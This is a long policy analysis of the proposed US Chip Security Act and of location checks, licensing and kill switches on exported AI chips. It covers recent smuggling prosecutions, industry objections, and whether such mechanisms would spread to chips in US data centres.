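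Many advocates of export controls want the US to keep its lead so that it can develop and deploy AI faster. In a July 2025 report, CNAS expects the country with the strongest computing base to train the most advanced systems, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that produce further breakthroughs, in a cycle that makes it hard for others to catch up. The Center for AI Safety says in its explainer that the US can use its advantage to deploy more AI across the economy. Wang wants Americans to settle their fears about AI to pull ahead. These may be good reasons to keep a lead, but none of them involves using it to slow down.

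Parrack's proposed cap on the computation that labs use for research would have to apply to labs in the United States, and someone would have to check that they complied. Location checks on exported chips could help make the cap acceptable, but they could not reveal whether a company in Texas had exceeded it.

### How much chip tracking adds to the lead

Smuggled chips may matter less to the US lead over China than chips that the US government allows companies to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million is more than 20 times the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024. A location check would not flag the exported H200s, because they would be with their approved buyers.

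Timing further reduces how much export-only mechanisms contribute to safety. Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, the first requirements might not take effect until the end of 2027. Rehman expects AI to become far more powerful before some of the bill's deadlines, and wants Commerce to act well ahead of them. If the purpose is to give US developers a few extra months at a critical stage, mechanisms that take effect after that stage won't help.

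Tracking could still matter beyond its direct effect on smuggling. Parrack lists the failure of export controls among the main objections to pacing, and a government that could not tell whether its controls were working would be reluctant to let its own developers slow down. Reliable evidence of where exported chips were could remove one reason for that reluctance, though it would not show how much computing capacity China was renting or making.

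### Limiting developers outside US rules

A second defence of export mechanisms is that the US has other ways to govern its own companies and should use hardware where it has no other means. Congress cannot regulate a developer in Shenzhen as it can one in Texas, but it can restrict that developer's supply of chips.

Some evidence suggests that restricting chips works. The Center for AI Safety says that DeepSeek tried and failed to train on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek's chief executive considers US controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources but notes that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model priced far below its US rivals.

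The defence is also weaker when US rules are weak, because a Chinese developer's being outside US law matters for safety only to the extent that the law would have made that developer more careful. The federal government no longer requires developers to report large training runs.

The defence applies less well to allies. A French developer is also outside US law, but neither the export licence nor the security mechanism sets a safety standard for developers the US government trusts.

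Restricting chips could also encourage China to make more of its own. The Center for AI Safety's explainer puts Huawei's production at only 200,000 AI chips a year, but that figure looks out of date. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026, including 907,000 of the more powerful 910C.

Even so, Huawei is far from replacing Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, counting both the number of chips and their speed. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict its main ways of expanding production.

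High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to an AI chip's processor so that data can reach it quickly, is a particular bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The objection that controls spur rival chipmaking is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. It also applies mainly to denying chips. Checking where permitted chips have gone gives buyers less incentive to switch suppliers, unless they strongly dislike the checks.

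Better algorithms could undermine the controls sooner. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, in about two years and five months Horinger's present capacity would be enough for work that would occupy all of Colossus 2 today.

CNAS replies that efficiency has not made computing power less important, since whoever has the most computing power can also improve and deploy the most efficient models. That is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep careless people from getting a particular ability, because the virus in the earlier example would be just as dangerous if US developers had since built better models. Export controls can delay the spread of such an ability, but the delay is useful only if someone uses it to prepare defences.

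### Whether tracking would allow narrower controls

Better tracking might also let the US government replace broad export restrictions with more selective ones. CNAS explains that officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so the licensing rules cover every shipment above certain performance levels, whatever the buyer intends. Dangerous models need less hardware each year, so these rules have to keep expanding to achieve the same purpose. As they expand, they burden more harmless users and give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers.

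In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with "capabilities of concern", and said it could exempt such chips from export controls. This idea was more relevant to AI safety than a location check, because it concerned what buyers could train. But the exemption would have rewarded companies for limiting exported chips, and a US developer buying chips for domestic use would have had no reason to want the limit.

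The Center for AI Safety argues that with location verification, the US could sell more chips to trusted partners and still catch diversion. Foreign developers might then stay with US chips, over which Washington has some influence, instead of moving to Huawei's. Without verification, the US can either block shipments to countries with a high risk of smuggling, which encourages them to look for Chinese suppliers, or allow the shipments and accept that some chips will reach China.

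The safety benefit depends on what the additional chips are used for. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that gets chips sooner poses no threat, but more exports also add computing capacity in more places, and foreign data centres can rent it to almost anyone. Bresnick (2026) warns in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the US advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

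This is hard to reconcile with the argument from a lead, which requires Chinese developers to have less computing power. The two are compatible only if the extra exports go to customers who will not rent capacity to those developers or help their models spread, and tracking cannot confirm that.

### What supporters say the bill is for

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say less about AI safety than the names of the bill or the Center for AI Safety might suggest. Their stated aims fall into three groups.

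| Supporter | Preventing diversion | National security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill's sponsors | Stop smuggling to China | Keep advanced chips from the Chinese Communist Party | Not part of their main case for this bill |
| Center for AI Safety | Catch smugglers and save BIS's limited resources | Deny chips to foreign militaries and repressive police; keep the US lead | None stated in its case for the bill |
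| Foundation for American Innovation | Confirm that chips reach their intended buyers | Prevent military and cyber uses by adversaries | None stated in its case for the bill |
| CNAS, on chip mechanisms in general | Detect smuggling and find out which countries resell chips | Stop untrusted buyers from training advanced models | Check compliance with reporting rules and international agreements |

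The sponsors' arguments for the bill closely match its scope. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the location requirements as meant to prevent smuggling to China. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate version, calls keeping chips from the Chinese Communists a national security issue.

In its explainer and fact sheet, the Center for AI Safety discusses smuggling, military power, human rights and competition. It does not argue in either document that the bill would prevent loss of control or make US developers test their models, so it does not overstate the bill's effect on AI safety.

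Some of its national security examples fall outside the bill's scope. In one, a US company pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because its chip software powered simulations of hypersonic missiles for the Chinese military. A location check on an AI processor would not have revealed a sale of software. Another example is US chips found in Russian military equipment in Ukraine, but most chips in weapons are much simpler than the data-centre chips the bill covers. The example of AI chips in systems that track Uyghurs is closer to what the bill addresses, if the chips were diverted rather than lawfully sold.

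The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025). It wants to spread US AI technology around the world without helping adversaries, and it presents location checks as a way to do both. It wrote this in July 2025, before the drafters narrowed the bill to illegal diversion.

Only CNAS explicitly argues for using chip mechanisms to govern AI as well as to control exports, and it published that argument five months before the Chip Security Act was introduced. But the purposes it lists for location verification are detecting smuggling and identifying the countries or companies that resell chips to China. CNAS connects its broader aims to other mechanisms, such as offline licensing and hardware that reports how much computation a model used or what kind of data went into its training, and the Act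 requires neither of these.

CNAS suggested that some of that hardware could help enforce the domestic reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order six weeks after CNAS published the paper, removing the main US safety rule that the mechanisms could have helped enforce.

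## Whether mechanisms built for exports would spread to domestic chips

Chip mechanisms could reach US data centres even if there is no US safety rule for them to enforce. A chipmaker that has to put a feature in exported chips may find it simplest to put it in all its chips.

### One design or two

A chipmaker may not know which country a chip will go to when production starts. If all its chips are alike, it can decide late, or move stock from a customer in Norway to one in Texas. It loses that flexibility if it makes a separate export model, as Nvidia found in 2025 when a new licence requirement applied to H20s it already had in stock.

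A shared design would, however, add the cost of a feature that US customers have no duty to use. It is cheaper when the feature's cost per chip, multiplied by the number of US chips, is less than the one-off cost of designing, testing and stocking a second version. Petrie's security blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The price of an H100 is about $40,000, according to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Half a per cent of that is $200, but the real cost would be lower because the price also covers memory, packaging and profit. If, for example, the feature cost $20 per chip and a second version cost $100 million, the shared design would be cheaper unless the maker sold more than five million chips in the United States.

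A maker can also turn one design into two products. After testing a finished chip, the factory can permanently disable part of it by blowing microscopic fuses. To limit a security feature to exports, the factory would leave it working in exported chips and disable it in domestic ones. Chipmakers already sell different products in different markets. CSIS reports an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

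If the maker disables the feature by blowing a fuse, it can't be turned back on. If the maker disables it in firmware, whoever signs the firmware could switch it on later, even in chips already running in the US. Only the second kind of chip would be useful to a future regulator, though a buyer might see no difference between the two at purchase.

### What a maker could keep out of US chips

| Mechanism | How to confine it to exports | Cost of confining it | What would extend it to US chips |
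|---|---|---|---|
| Software telemetry, such as Fleet Intelligence | Require only foreign customers to install it | Almost none | New terms of sale, or a law |
| Firmware licensing | Load different firmware on exported chips and mark them permanently | Two versions to test, maintain and keep apart | A signed update that owners install |
| Security blocks spread across the chip | Blow fuses in domestic chips, or design a second chip | Low for fuses, high for a second design | A signed update, unless the fuses are blown |
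| Separate guarantee processor | Leave it out when assembling domestic hardware | Two kinds of assembly | New or retrofitted hardware |

Software telemetry is the easiest of these mechanisms to limit to exported chips or extend to domestic ones, because Nvidia could require US customers to use Fleet Intelligence without changing how the chips are made.

Firmware licensing is harder to confine to exported chips. The owner of an exported chip would try to load the US firmware, which runs without a licence and carries a genuine Nvidia signature. To prevent this, the factory would have to mark exported chips permanently, and the US firmware would have to check for the mark and stop running if it found one. Exported chips would also have to reject older firmware that lacked this check.

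Even if that worked, chips sold in the US would be worth more to buyers in China than exported ones, because they would run indefinitely while exported chips would stop when their licences expired. Smugglers would then have a stronger reason to buy chips in the US.

Whether dedicated circuits would spread to domestic chips depends on where they sit. A maker would probably leave blocks scattered through the chip in every unit, because removing them would require a new design. The guarantee processor is a separate component, so an assembler could omit it from domestic chips. A maker might well want it left out, since nobody yet knows how much it would slow the AI chip, and US developers would not willingly buy a slower chip to make exports easier to police.

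Ansari gives another reason to expect different hardware in the two markets. Adapting the H100's existing counters would be the cheapest way to meter computation but the weakest against an adversary. Ansari would therefore use the counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve sealed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. Under that plan, building a strong export mechanism would contribute little to the domestic one.

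Export policy could lead makers to build the mechanisms into domestic chips too. CNAS (2024) proposes that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions. A maker unsure where its chips would end up could then build the features into all of them, so that any it exported would qualify for the exemption. A US cloud company might also prefer such chips because it could resell them abroad without modifying them.

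The Chip Security Act would not force a decision on circuits soon, because only its optional second stage could require new hardware.

### Where smuggled chips left lawful channels

Prosecutors and export officials have their own reason to want domestic chips covered, because smugglers can buy chips inside the United States. Four recent criminal cases illustrate the problem. The accounts below are allegations, except for one set of guilty pleas.

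In the largest case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were sent to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

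The paperwork was false from the start, but the servers left lawful channels only in Southeast Asia, after a declared export and a declared reexport. An export-only rule would therefore have covered them. Whether it would have exposed the scheme depends on how the servers would have been checked. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

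The Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept periodic audits, but replicas can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels. A replica has no key, so it cannot sign the random number that a landmark server sends. The server would have received no valid reply from the warehouse, perhaps months before the August audit. The buyer could have explained the missing replies by saying the servers were still in storage, so an inspector would have had to switch a few on and ask for signed replies.

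The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces a new indictment in the same case, which adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao. The indictment alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide who the orders were for. A timing check could have shown that the servers were not at the locations listed in the paperwork, but it would not have identified the real customer.

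Operation Gatekeeper, a case made public in December 2025, involved a different route. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China found that Hsu had ordered 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 of these GPUs from Lenovo for $55.6 million. The first 32 boards were to be collected from Lenovo's distributor. At that price, about $23,000 per GPU, $160 million would buy roughly 7,000 GPUs, which in a single cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days at peak speed.

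In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that straw buyers obtained GPUs by claiming they were for US customers, or for customers in countries to which exports needed no licence. They also allege that workers at several US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

If sellers had fitted a mechanism only to exports, smuggled GPUs that were sold as if for US customers would probably not have had it. The sellers would have had no reason to fit it, and the smugglers would not have done so. GPUs that a seller believed were going to a third country might have had it.

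The third case has the same weakness. Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa that never handled any property, bought GPUs with help from an electronics firm in Alabama. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the group sent 400 A100s to China without a licence. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The older A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, so 400 would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

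In the fourth case, no chips left lawful channels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order, supposedly from a company in Thailand, for 750 servers at about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips. The server company noticed that one person copied on an email ran a business in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also fell through.

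| Case | Where the chips left lawful channels | Would an export-only mechanism have caught them? |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion of servers | In Southeast Asia, after declared shipments | Probably, with signed replies; perhaps not, with audits alone |
| Operation Gatekeeper | In the US, at least for the GPUs sold as domestic goods | Probably not for those GPUs |
| Tampa front company | In the US, on export without a licence | Probably not |
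| Thai purchase orders | They didn't; the sales failed | Not needed, though it would have covered the servers |

By value, most of the trade in these cases went through declared exports. The $160 million in the Gatekeeper pleas is about 6 per cent of $2.5 billion, though some of the $2.5 billion may not have gone to China. The schemes investigators have found may also be unrepresentative of those they have missed. If export checks worked, the share going through declared exports would fall, because smugglers would turn to sellers in the United States.

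A dormant feature would not close that gap, because a chip whose location check is off cannot detect that it has left Texas. The check would have to run from the day of the US sale, with a record of the buyer and the intended address, and someone would have to follow up when a chip stopped responding. Officials would need a power other than the Chip Security Act to require this.

Wider coverage for this purpose would not have to start with frontier developers. The domestic buyers in these cases were a small Houston company, straw purchasers and a supposed estate agency. Congress could require sellers to verify bulk buyers and report resales, which would not require any chip feature. The failed Thai orders show that ordinary customer checks sometimes work. If Congress chose location checks instead, it could let a company such as Google vouch for its own chips, as the June text allows abroad.

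### The case for keeping the option open

Supporters of universal scope see an advantage in building mechanisms before anyone agrees on a domestic rule, because working hardware would already be in place if a crisis made Congress or a group of governments want limits on training. O'Gara and colleagues say such mechanisms can "create optionality", since researchers cannot foresee every future use or know which uses will be desirable.

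Alexander makes a similar case for Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. In the proposal's scenario, the plan does not become politically feasible until 2028 or 2029. Until then, Alexander favours low-risk, reversible steps that would make decisive action possible later.

Governments can put mechanisms into most of the world's AI chips because only a few companies make those chips. Ansari expects that concentration to weaken in roughly the time it would take to develop and deploy the mechanisms. A government that waited for a treaty before starting the engineering might no longer have enough influence over the chip supply.

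Plan A also offers a way to test how much an export mandate would contribute. Its rules for chips include:

- registration and inspection of chip factories;
- registration of buyers, who would need permission to resell;
- registration of data centres, with strong protection against cyberattack;
- software that would eventually let either the US or China halt the chips at any time;
- public information about training runs, and proof of what code a data centre is running.

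The Chip Security Act's optional record of chips would give Commerce some practice at registering buyers and data centres, mostly abroad. Location checks would provide trusted servers and experience with false alarms. None of that would allow anyone to halt a chip or verify a training run. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are also the least mature, and an export mandate satisfied by audits or location pings would do little to develop them. Export mechanisms would therefore make it only slightly easier to govern domestic chips, unless a later mandate includes licensing or metering.

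### The case against building the switch

Critics see this prospect as function creep, in which a government adopts a tool for one purpose and later uses it for another. Catching smugglers has broad support, so Congress might approve a mechanism for that purpose that it would reject for controlling American companies. Once those companies' chips contained the mechanism, extending its use would take much less effort than building it.

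Some advocates of chip mechanisms accept part of this. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Alexander, defending Plan A against the charge that it would create a "global panopticon", concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. For example, a government could adopt Plan A's ban on new open-weight models without its requirement that companies publish their research so that others could catch up.

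Alexander's main reply is that the US already inspects factories and pharmacies that handle controlled drugs such as Xanax, and has not become a surveillance state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries for regulatory burden, but would leave most people unaffected. The small number of chips involved supports this last point. As of 2023, high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

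The comparison with drug regulation fits registration and inspection well. It fits software that halts chips less well, because withholding a digital signature could shut down chips across the country, and drug inspectors have no similar power over pharmacies. The critics' worry is strongest for mechanisms that can stop chips from working, and much weaker for those that only confirm the location of a data centre already in public view.

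Both camps may also overestimate how much the government's power over US developers depends on chips. Alexander notes that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed its return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The ban restricted a US frontier developer more than any location check would, and it required no chip feature. A chip mechanism would matter most if a developer refused to comply with an order, or if officials could not tell whether it had complied.

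Export conditions can also become more demanding without spreading to domestic chips. Alexander describes rules from January 2026, adopted as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities and check that those customers do the same for their own customers. The customers must also promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. These rules go well beyond tracking hardware, but they apply to chips sold abroad.

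Companies could use these features more widely without a new law. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms* describes how Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining for a commercial reason, to keep some of its GPUs available for gaming. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers could use similar features to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who train AI on cheaper consumer GPUs. A US developer that depends on Nvidia might face new terms of sale sooner than a new federal law. Google would be less exposed because it designs its own TPUs.

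### What would still be missing

Neither a domestic safety regime nor domestic control would follow automatically from an export mandate. The table sets out what each would need.

| Step | For a domestic safety rule or treaty | For domestic control by officials | What an export mandate would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature in US chips | Needed | Needed | The feature, if makers use one design and leave it intact |
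| Law | A statute limiting training, or a treaty with domestic legal force | A new statute, or an official willing to stretch an old one | No authority over chips in the US |
| Keys | A trusted licence issuer, or several governments together | Influence over whoever holds the key | Little if it requires location checks; a great deal if it requires licensing |
| Thresholds | A limit on training that experts can revise | None, if officials can choose their targets | None |
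| An authority | Staff who can judge training runs and test models | Any agency able to give orders to the key holder | Officials who know chips and buyers but have no expertise in AI models |

A safety regime needs every row of the table, but arbitrary control requires neither a threshold nor people who understand AI models. An export mandate for licensing would therefore go further toward enabling misuse than toward establishing a working safety rule, because it would create the power to stop chips without standards for when to use it. Splitting the key among several governments, as Foster suggests, would reduce the risk of domestic misuse, but a mandate aimed only at smuggling would give Congress little reason to share the key.

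A mandate for location checks raises much less concern on either side. It would leave almost everything in the table still to do, and the lack of a law limiting US training is a substantial barrier. Congress would have to debate such a limit openly, even if the chips already had a feature that could enforce it.

Lennart Heim, who researches the use of computing power to govern AI, has warned that designers should derive each mechanism from a stated threat. A signed reply that locates a chip to within 50 miles may be enough against a smuggler with a warehouse in Malaysia. It doesn't help against a US developer that skips safety tests, because the regulator then needs evidence about the training run and a way to stop it. If the threat is a hostile state with its own laboratories, the hardware also has to show signs of tampering that an inspector can find.

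Heim's warning is a problem for the option-value argument, which favours building tools before their purpose is settled. O'Gara and colleagues prefer flexible mechanisms because the risks will change. But *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms* notes that a mechanism made to verify one specific property might be easier to build, and it would also be harder to misuse.

If the stated threat is diversion of declared exports, a maker can use fuses to permanently disable the mechanism in every chip it sells in the United States. Critics of function creep would then have little to fear from those chips, but the mechanism could not be used to enforce a later safety rule on them or to detect smuggling by buyers who pose as domestic customers. If the threat includes smuggling from domestic sales, the location check has to work in US chips too, but a mechanism that can shut those chips down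 needs a separate justification.

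## Why industry objects and what a domestic mandate would add

Chip companies and their trade associations oppose the Chip Security Act even though it would not apply to clusters in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies such as Nvidia and AMD, came out against the bill in March 2026, saying it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026).

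The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose 80 members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, argues that the bill would drive foreign customers away. TechNet, another industry association, expects foreign governments to see the checks as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries most about hackers. In August 2025, Nvidia objected mainly to kill switches and hidden access to chips.

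The trade associations say they want to stop smuggling, but by other means. ITI's *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) supports raising the BIS budget by $215 million, or about 90 per cent. TechNet wants technical experts to agree on standards before Congress writes any mechanism into law.

### Feasibility, and what Nvidia told Foster

TechNet says location checks remain largely untested at scale. It adds that many secure data centres are "air-gapped", with little or no connection to outside networks, so their chips could not answer a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill gives these sites other ways to comply, including audits and company statements. It also points out that nobody can prove the checks work at global scale before deploying them at that scale.

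The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises the harder problem that BIS could not tell from an accurate location whether a chip in a Singapore server belongs to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The remote-access licence is better suited to that problem than the Chip Security Act.

Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia never doubted it could build the checks, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. He said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

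This is Foster's recollection of private conversations, and he has an interest in the bill because he co-sponsored it. Other evidence makes his account plausible. According to the Center for AI Safety, Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites demonstrations on H100s, and Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence.

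This evidence supports software checks in data centres whose owners cooperate, but it doesn't show that a check would withstand tampering by a smuggler with a well-equipped laboratory. SIA's statement applies better to tamper-resistant circuits than to the bill's first stage, in which Commerce could not require physical changes to hardware.

Nvidia's public tone has softened since it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement in November 2026. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) quotes Huang as promising to expand the company's safeguards while working with Congress and the administration. Nvidia also expressed confidence in Congress to limit which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern. Nvidia did not endorse the Chip Security Act in these statements, and a company can require software that reports a chip's location while still opposing anything that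 switches the chip off.

### Security holes

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* relies on the principle, widely shared among security engineers, that no single weakness should be able to bring down a whole system. A built-in off switch creates such a weakness because whoever gains control of it can use it. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and notes that its GPUs run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

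Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cite the Clipper chip of 1993. The US National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls and data while giving the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that access system. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

The Center for AI Safety distinguishes a timing check from the Clipper chip, which was designed to expose the content of messages. In a timing check, the software that replies to a landmark server doesn't need to read the chip's data or change its performance. The bill would not require a kill switch, and CSIS notes that the draft directs Commerce to ensure that any required mechanism does not introduce exploitable weaknesses. The concern about hospital scanners mostly doesn't apply, because the bill excludes products that companies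 do not design or market for data centres.

Supporters also cite Nvidia's own statement that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety says location software fits that description. It fits only partly, because software that the law requires is not optional, even if the owner installs it and can see what it does. Nvidia's distinction therefore applies better to Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia first offered it than to a legal mandate or Nvidia's own newer rule for foreign neoclouds.

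These replies do not answer one part of the security objection. Any program that connects to outside servers gives attackers something more to probe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that US government, military and infrastructure systems use the same models of chip, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where those systems are. It adds that old chips might keep the flaw long after the rules had changed. US owners avoid this risk if the mechanism is software they never install, but they may not if it is part of the firmware in every chip.

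The risk depends mostly on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who compromises a location check might learn where a chip is or fake its location, while one who compromises an off switch could shut down a data centre. Nvidia's strongest arguments concern off switches, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

### Customers' trust and lost sales

US chip companies made about three-quarters of their sales outside the United States in 2023, according to an industry figure cited by Flynn, and they spend part of that revenue on research at home. ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free" if the bill passed.

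TechNet explains why even a harmless check might deter buyers. Many countries have laws on where companies may store and process data. Even if the check revealed no user data, a foreign government could conclude that Washington was able to see into computers on its territory. It might then insist on local suppliers. Flynn told senators that such fears already influence policy, citing an EU proposal to assess reliance on foreign cloud services, which Flynn attributed to worries about a US "kill switch".

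ITI calls foreign concerns about US technology unfounded. Its position is consistent, because a company can still lose a contract over a buyer's false belief, but it suggests a remedy other than dropping the bill. Buyers are more likely to trust a check that they can inspect and that only reports a location.

The bill's text has also moved towards the critics. The June version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for clear guidance on how the rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and for flexibility where those laws require it. Another of ITI's complaints, made in Flynn's DQIndia article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* shortly before the House committee's vote in March 2026, was that the bill might lead to "workload verification methods". That phrase does not appear in the June text, so the complaint no longer applies.

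The June text, however, would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to give the required confirmation, so an innocent network fault could lead to a report to the US government about a foreign data centre. This qualifies a reassurance from the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

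The best reply to the objection about lost sales is that buyers currently have few alternatives, since Huawei is far from able to replace Nvidia. Demand for AI chips also currently exceeds supply, so if a suspicious buyer turns down a chip, another customer will probably take it. Both conditions could change by the 2030s, which makes ITI's warning more persuasive about US suppliers' long-term position than about next year's revenue.

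### The companies that would sell the checks

Some businesses expect the bill to increase sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) describes a letter to congressional leaders from six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology. They predict faster export approvals and larger chip deals, because sellers and buyers could show that they were obeying the rules.

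These companies could also profit directly from the mandate. One of them, GeoComply, confirms customers' locations for businesses such as the BBC and the betting company FanDuel. In February 2026, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published a paper urging Congress to pass the bill. They predicted that location verification would be the main way to comply with it.

Two of the paper's arguments deserve attention regardless of who makes them. First, financial companies already have to know where their online users are, because US sanctions bar them from serving people in certain places, and some have paid large fines for getting it wrong. Second, the paper repeats a report that DeepSeek used chips from foreign data centres that had passed inspection before someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. A single inspection would miss that scheme, but repeated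 timing checks might catch it.

The first comparison is limited because a betting app can combine many signals from a phone, while an AI chip in a data centre provides far fewer.

Opponents have money at stake as well. The Center for AI Safety quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A financial interest doesn't prove either side wrong, and other supporters have no obvious product to sell. Semafor reports that three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, pressed House leaders to include the bill in the defence package.

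### How the objections change for US clusters

Industry groups have made these arguments against a bill covering exported chips. Their implications for a domestic mandate are inferred and depend on the mechanism.

| Objection | Location checks in US clusters | Workload checks or operating licences in US clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Lost foreign sales | Smaller | Smaller, unless developers move abroad |
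| Feasibility | Smaller, because owners can cooperate and inspectors can visit | Larger, because the technology is less mature |
| Security holes | Somewhat larger, because more sensitive sites run the software | Much larger for licences, because a stolen key could stop US clusters |
| Customers' trust | Similar | Larger, if cloud customers fear that checks reveal their work |
| Outages of training runs | Very small | New for licences |
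| Exposure of trade secrets | Small | New for workload checks |
| Government power over developers | Small | New, and largest for licences |

Chipmakers would lose fewer sales under a domestic mandate because US developers that want the best chips can't escape the rule by buying from a Chinese supplier, and foreign buyers would face no new requirements. But a US developer could avoid the rule by building its next cluster abroad. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that some countries were offering very large investments and energy supplies to attract US AI companies. A strict domestic rule would make those offers more attractive unless it also covered clusters that US companies own overseas.

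A small loss of performance would matter more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that security mechanisms would add components, use power and slow the development of frontier models. If a mechanism slowed 100,000 H100s by 1 per cent, the owner would lose the equivalent of 1,000 chips, worth $40 million at $40,000 each. An occasional timing check would hardly slow a chip, but a guarantee processor that handled all of a chip's traffic might slow it by much more than 1 per cent.

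An outage caused by a licence failing in error could be expensive. The same 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion, or about $2.7 million a day over four years of use. A week's stoppage would therefore waste roughly $19 million, before counting staff, buildings or lost time against competitors.

The main danger is a failure that stops every chip at once, which could result from an expired signing key, a bad firmware update or an attack on the licence issuer. Nvidia warns about this kind of single point of failure. Failures of individual chips are easier to handle, because developers already save their progress and restart when a chip breaks. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly failing its licence check on any given day, a cluster of 100,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure each day and would average about nine failures over a 90-day run.

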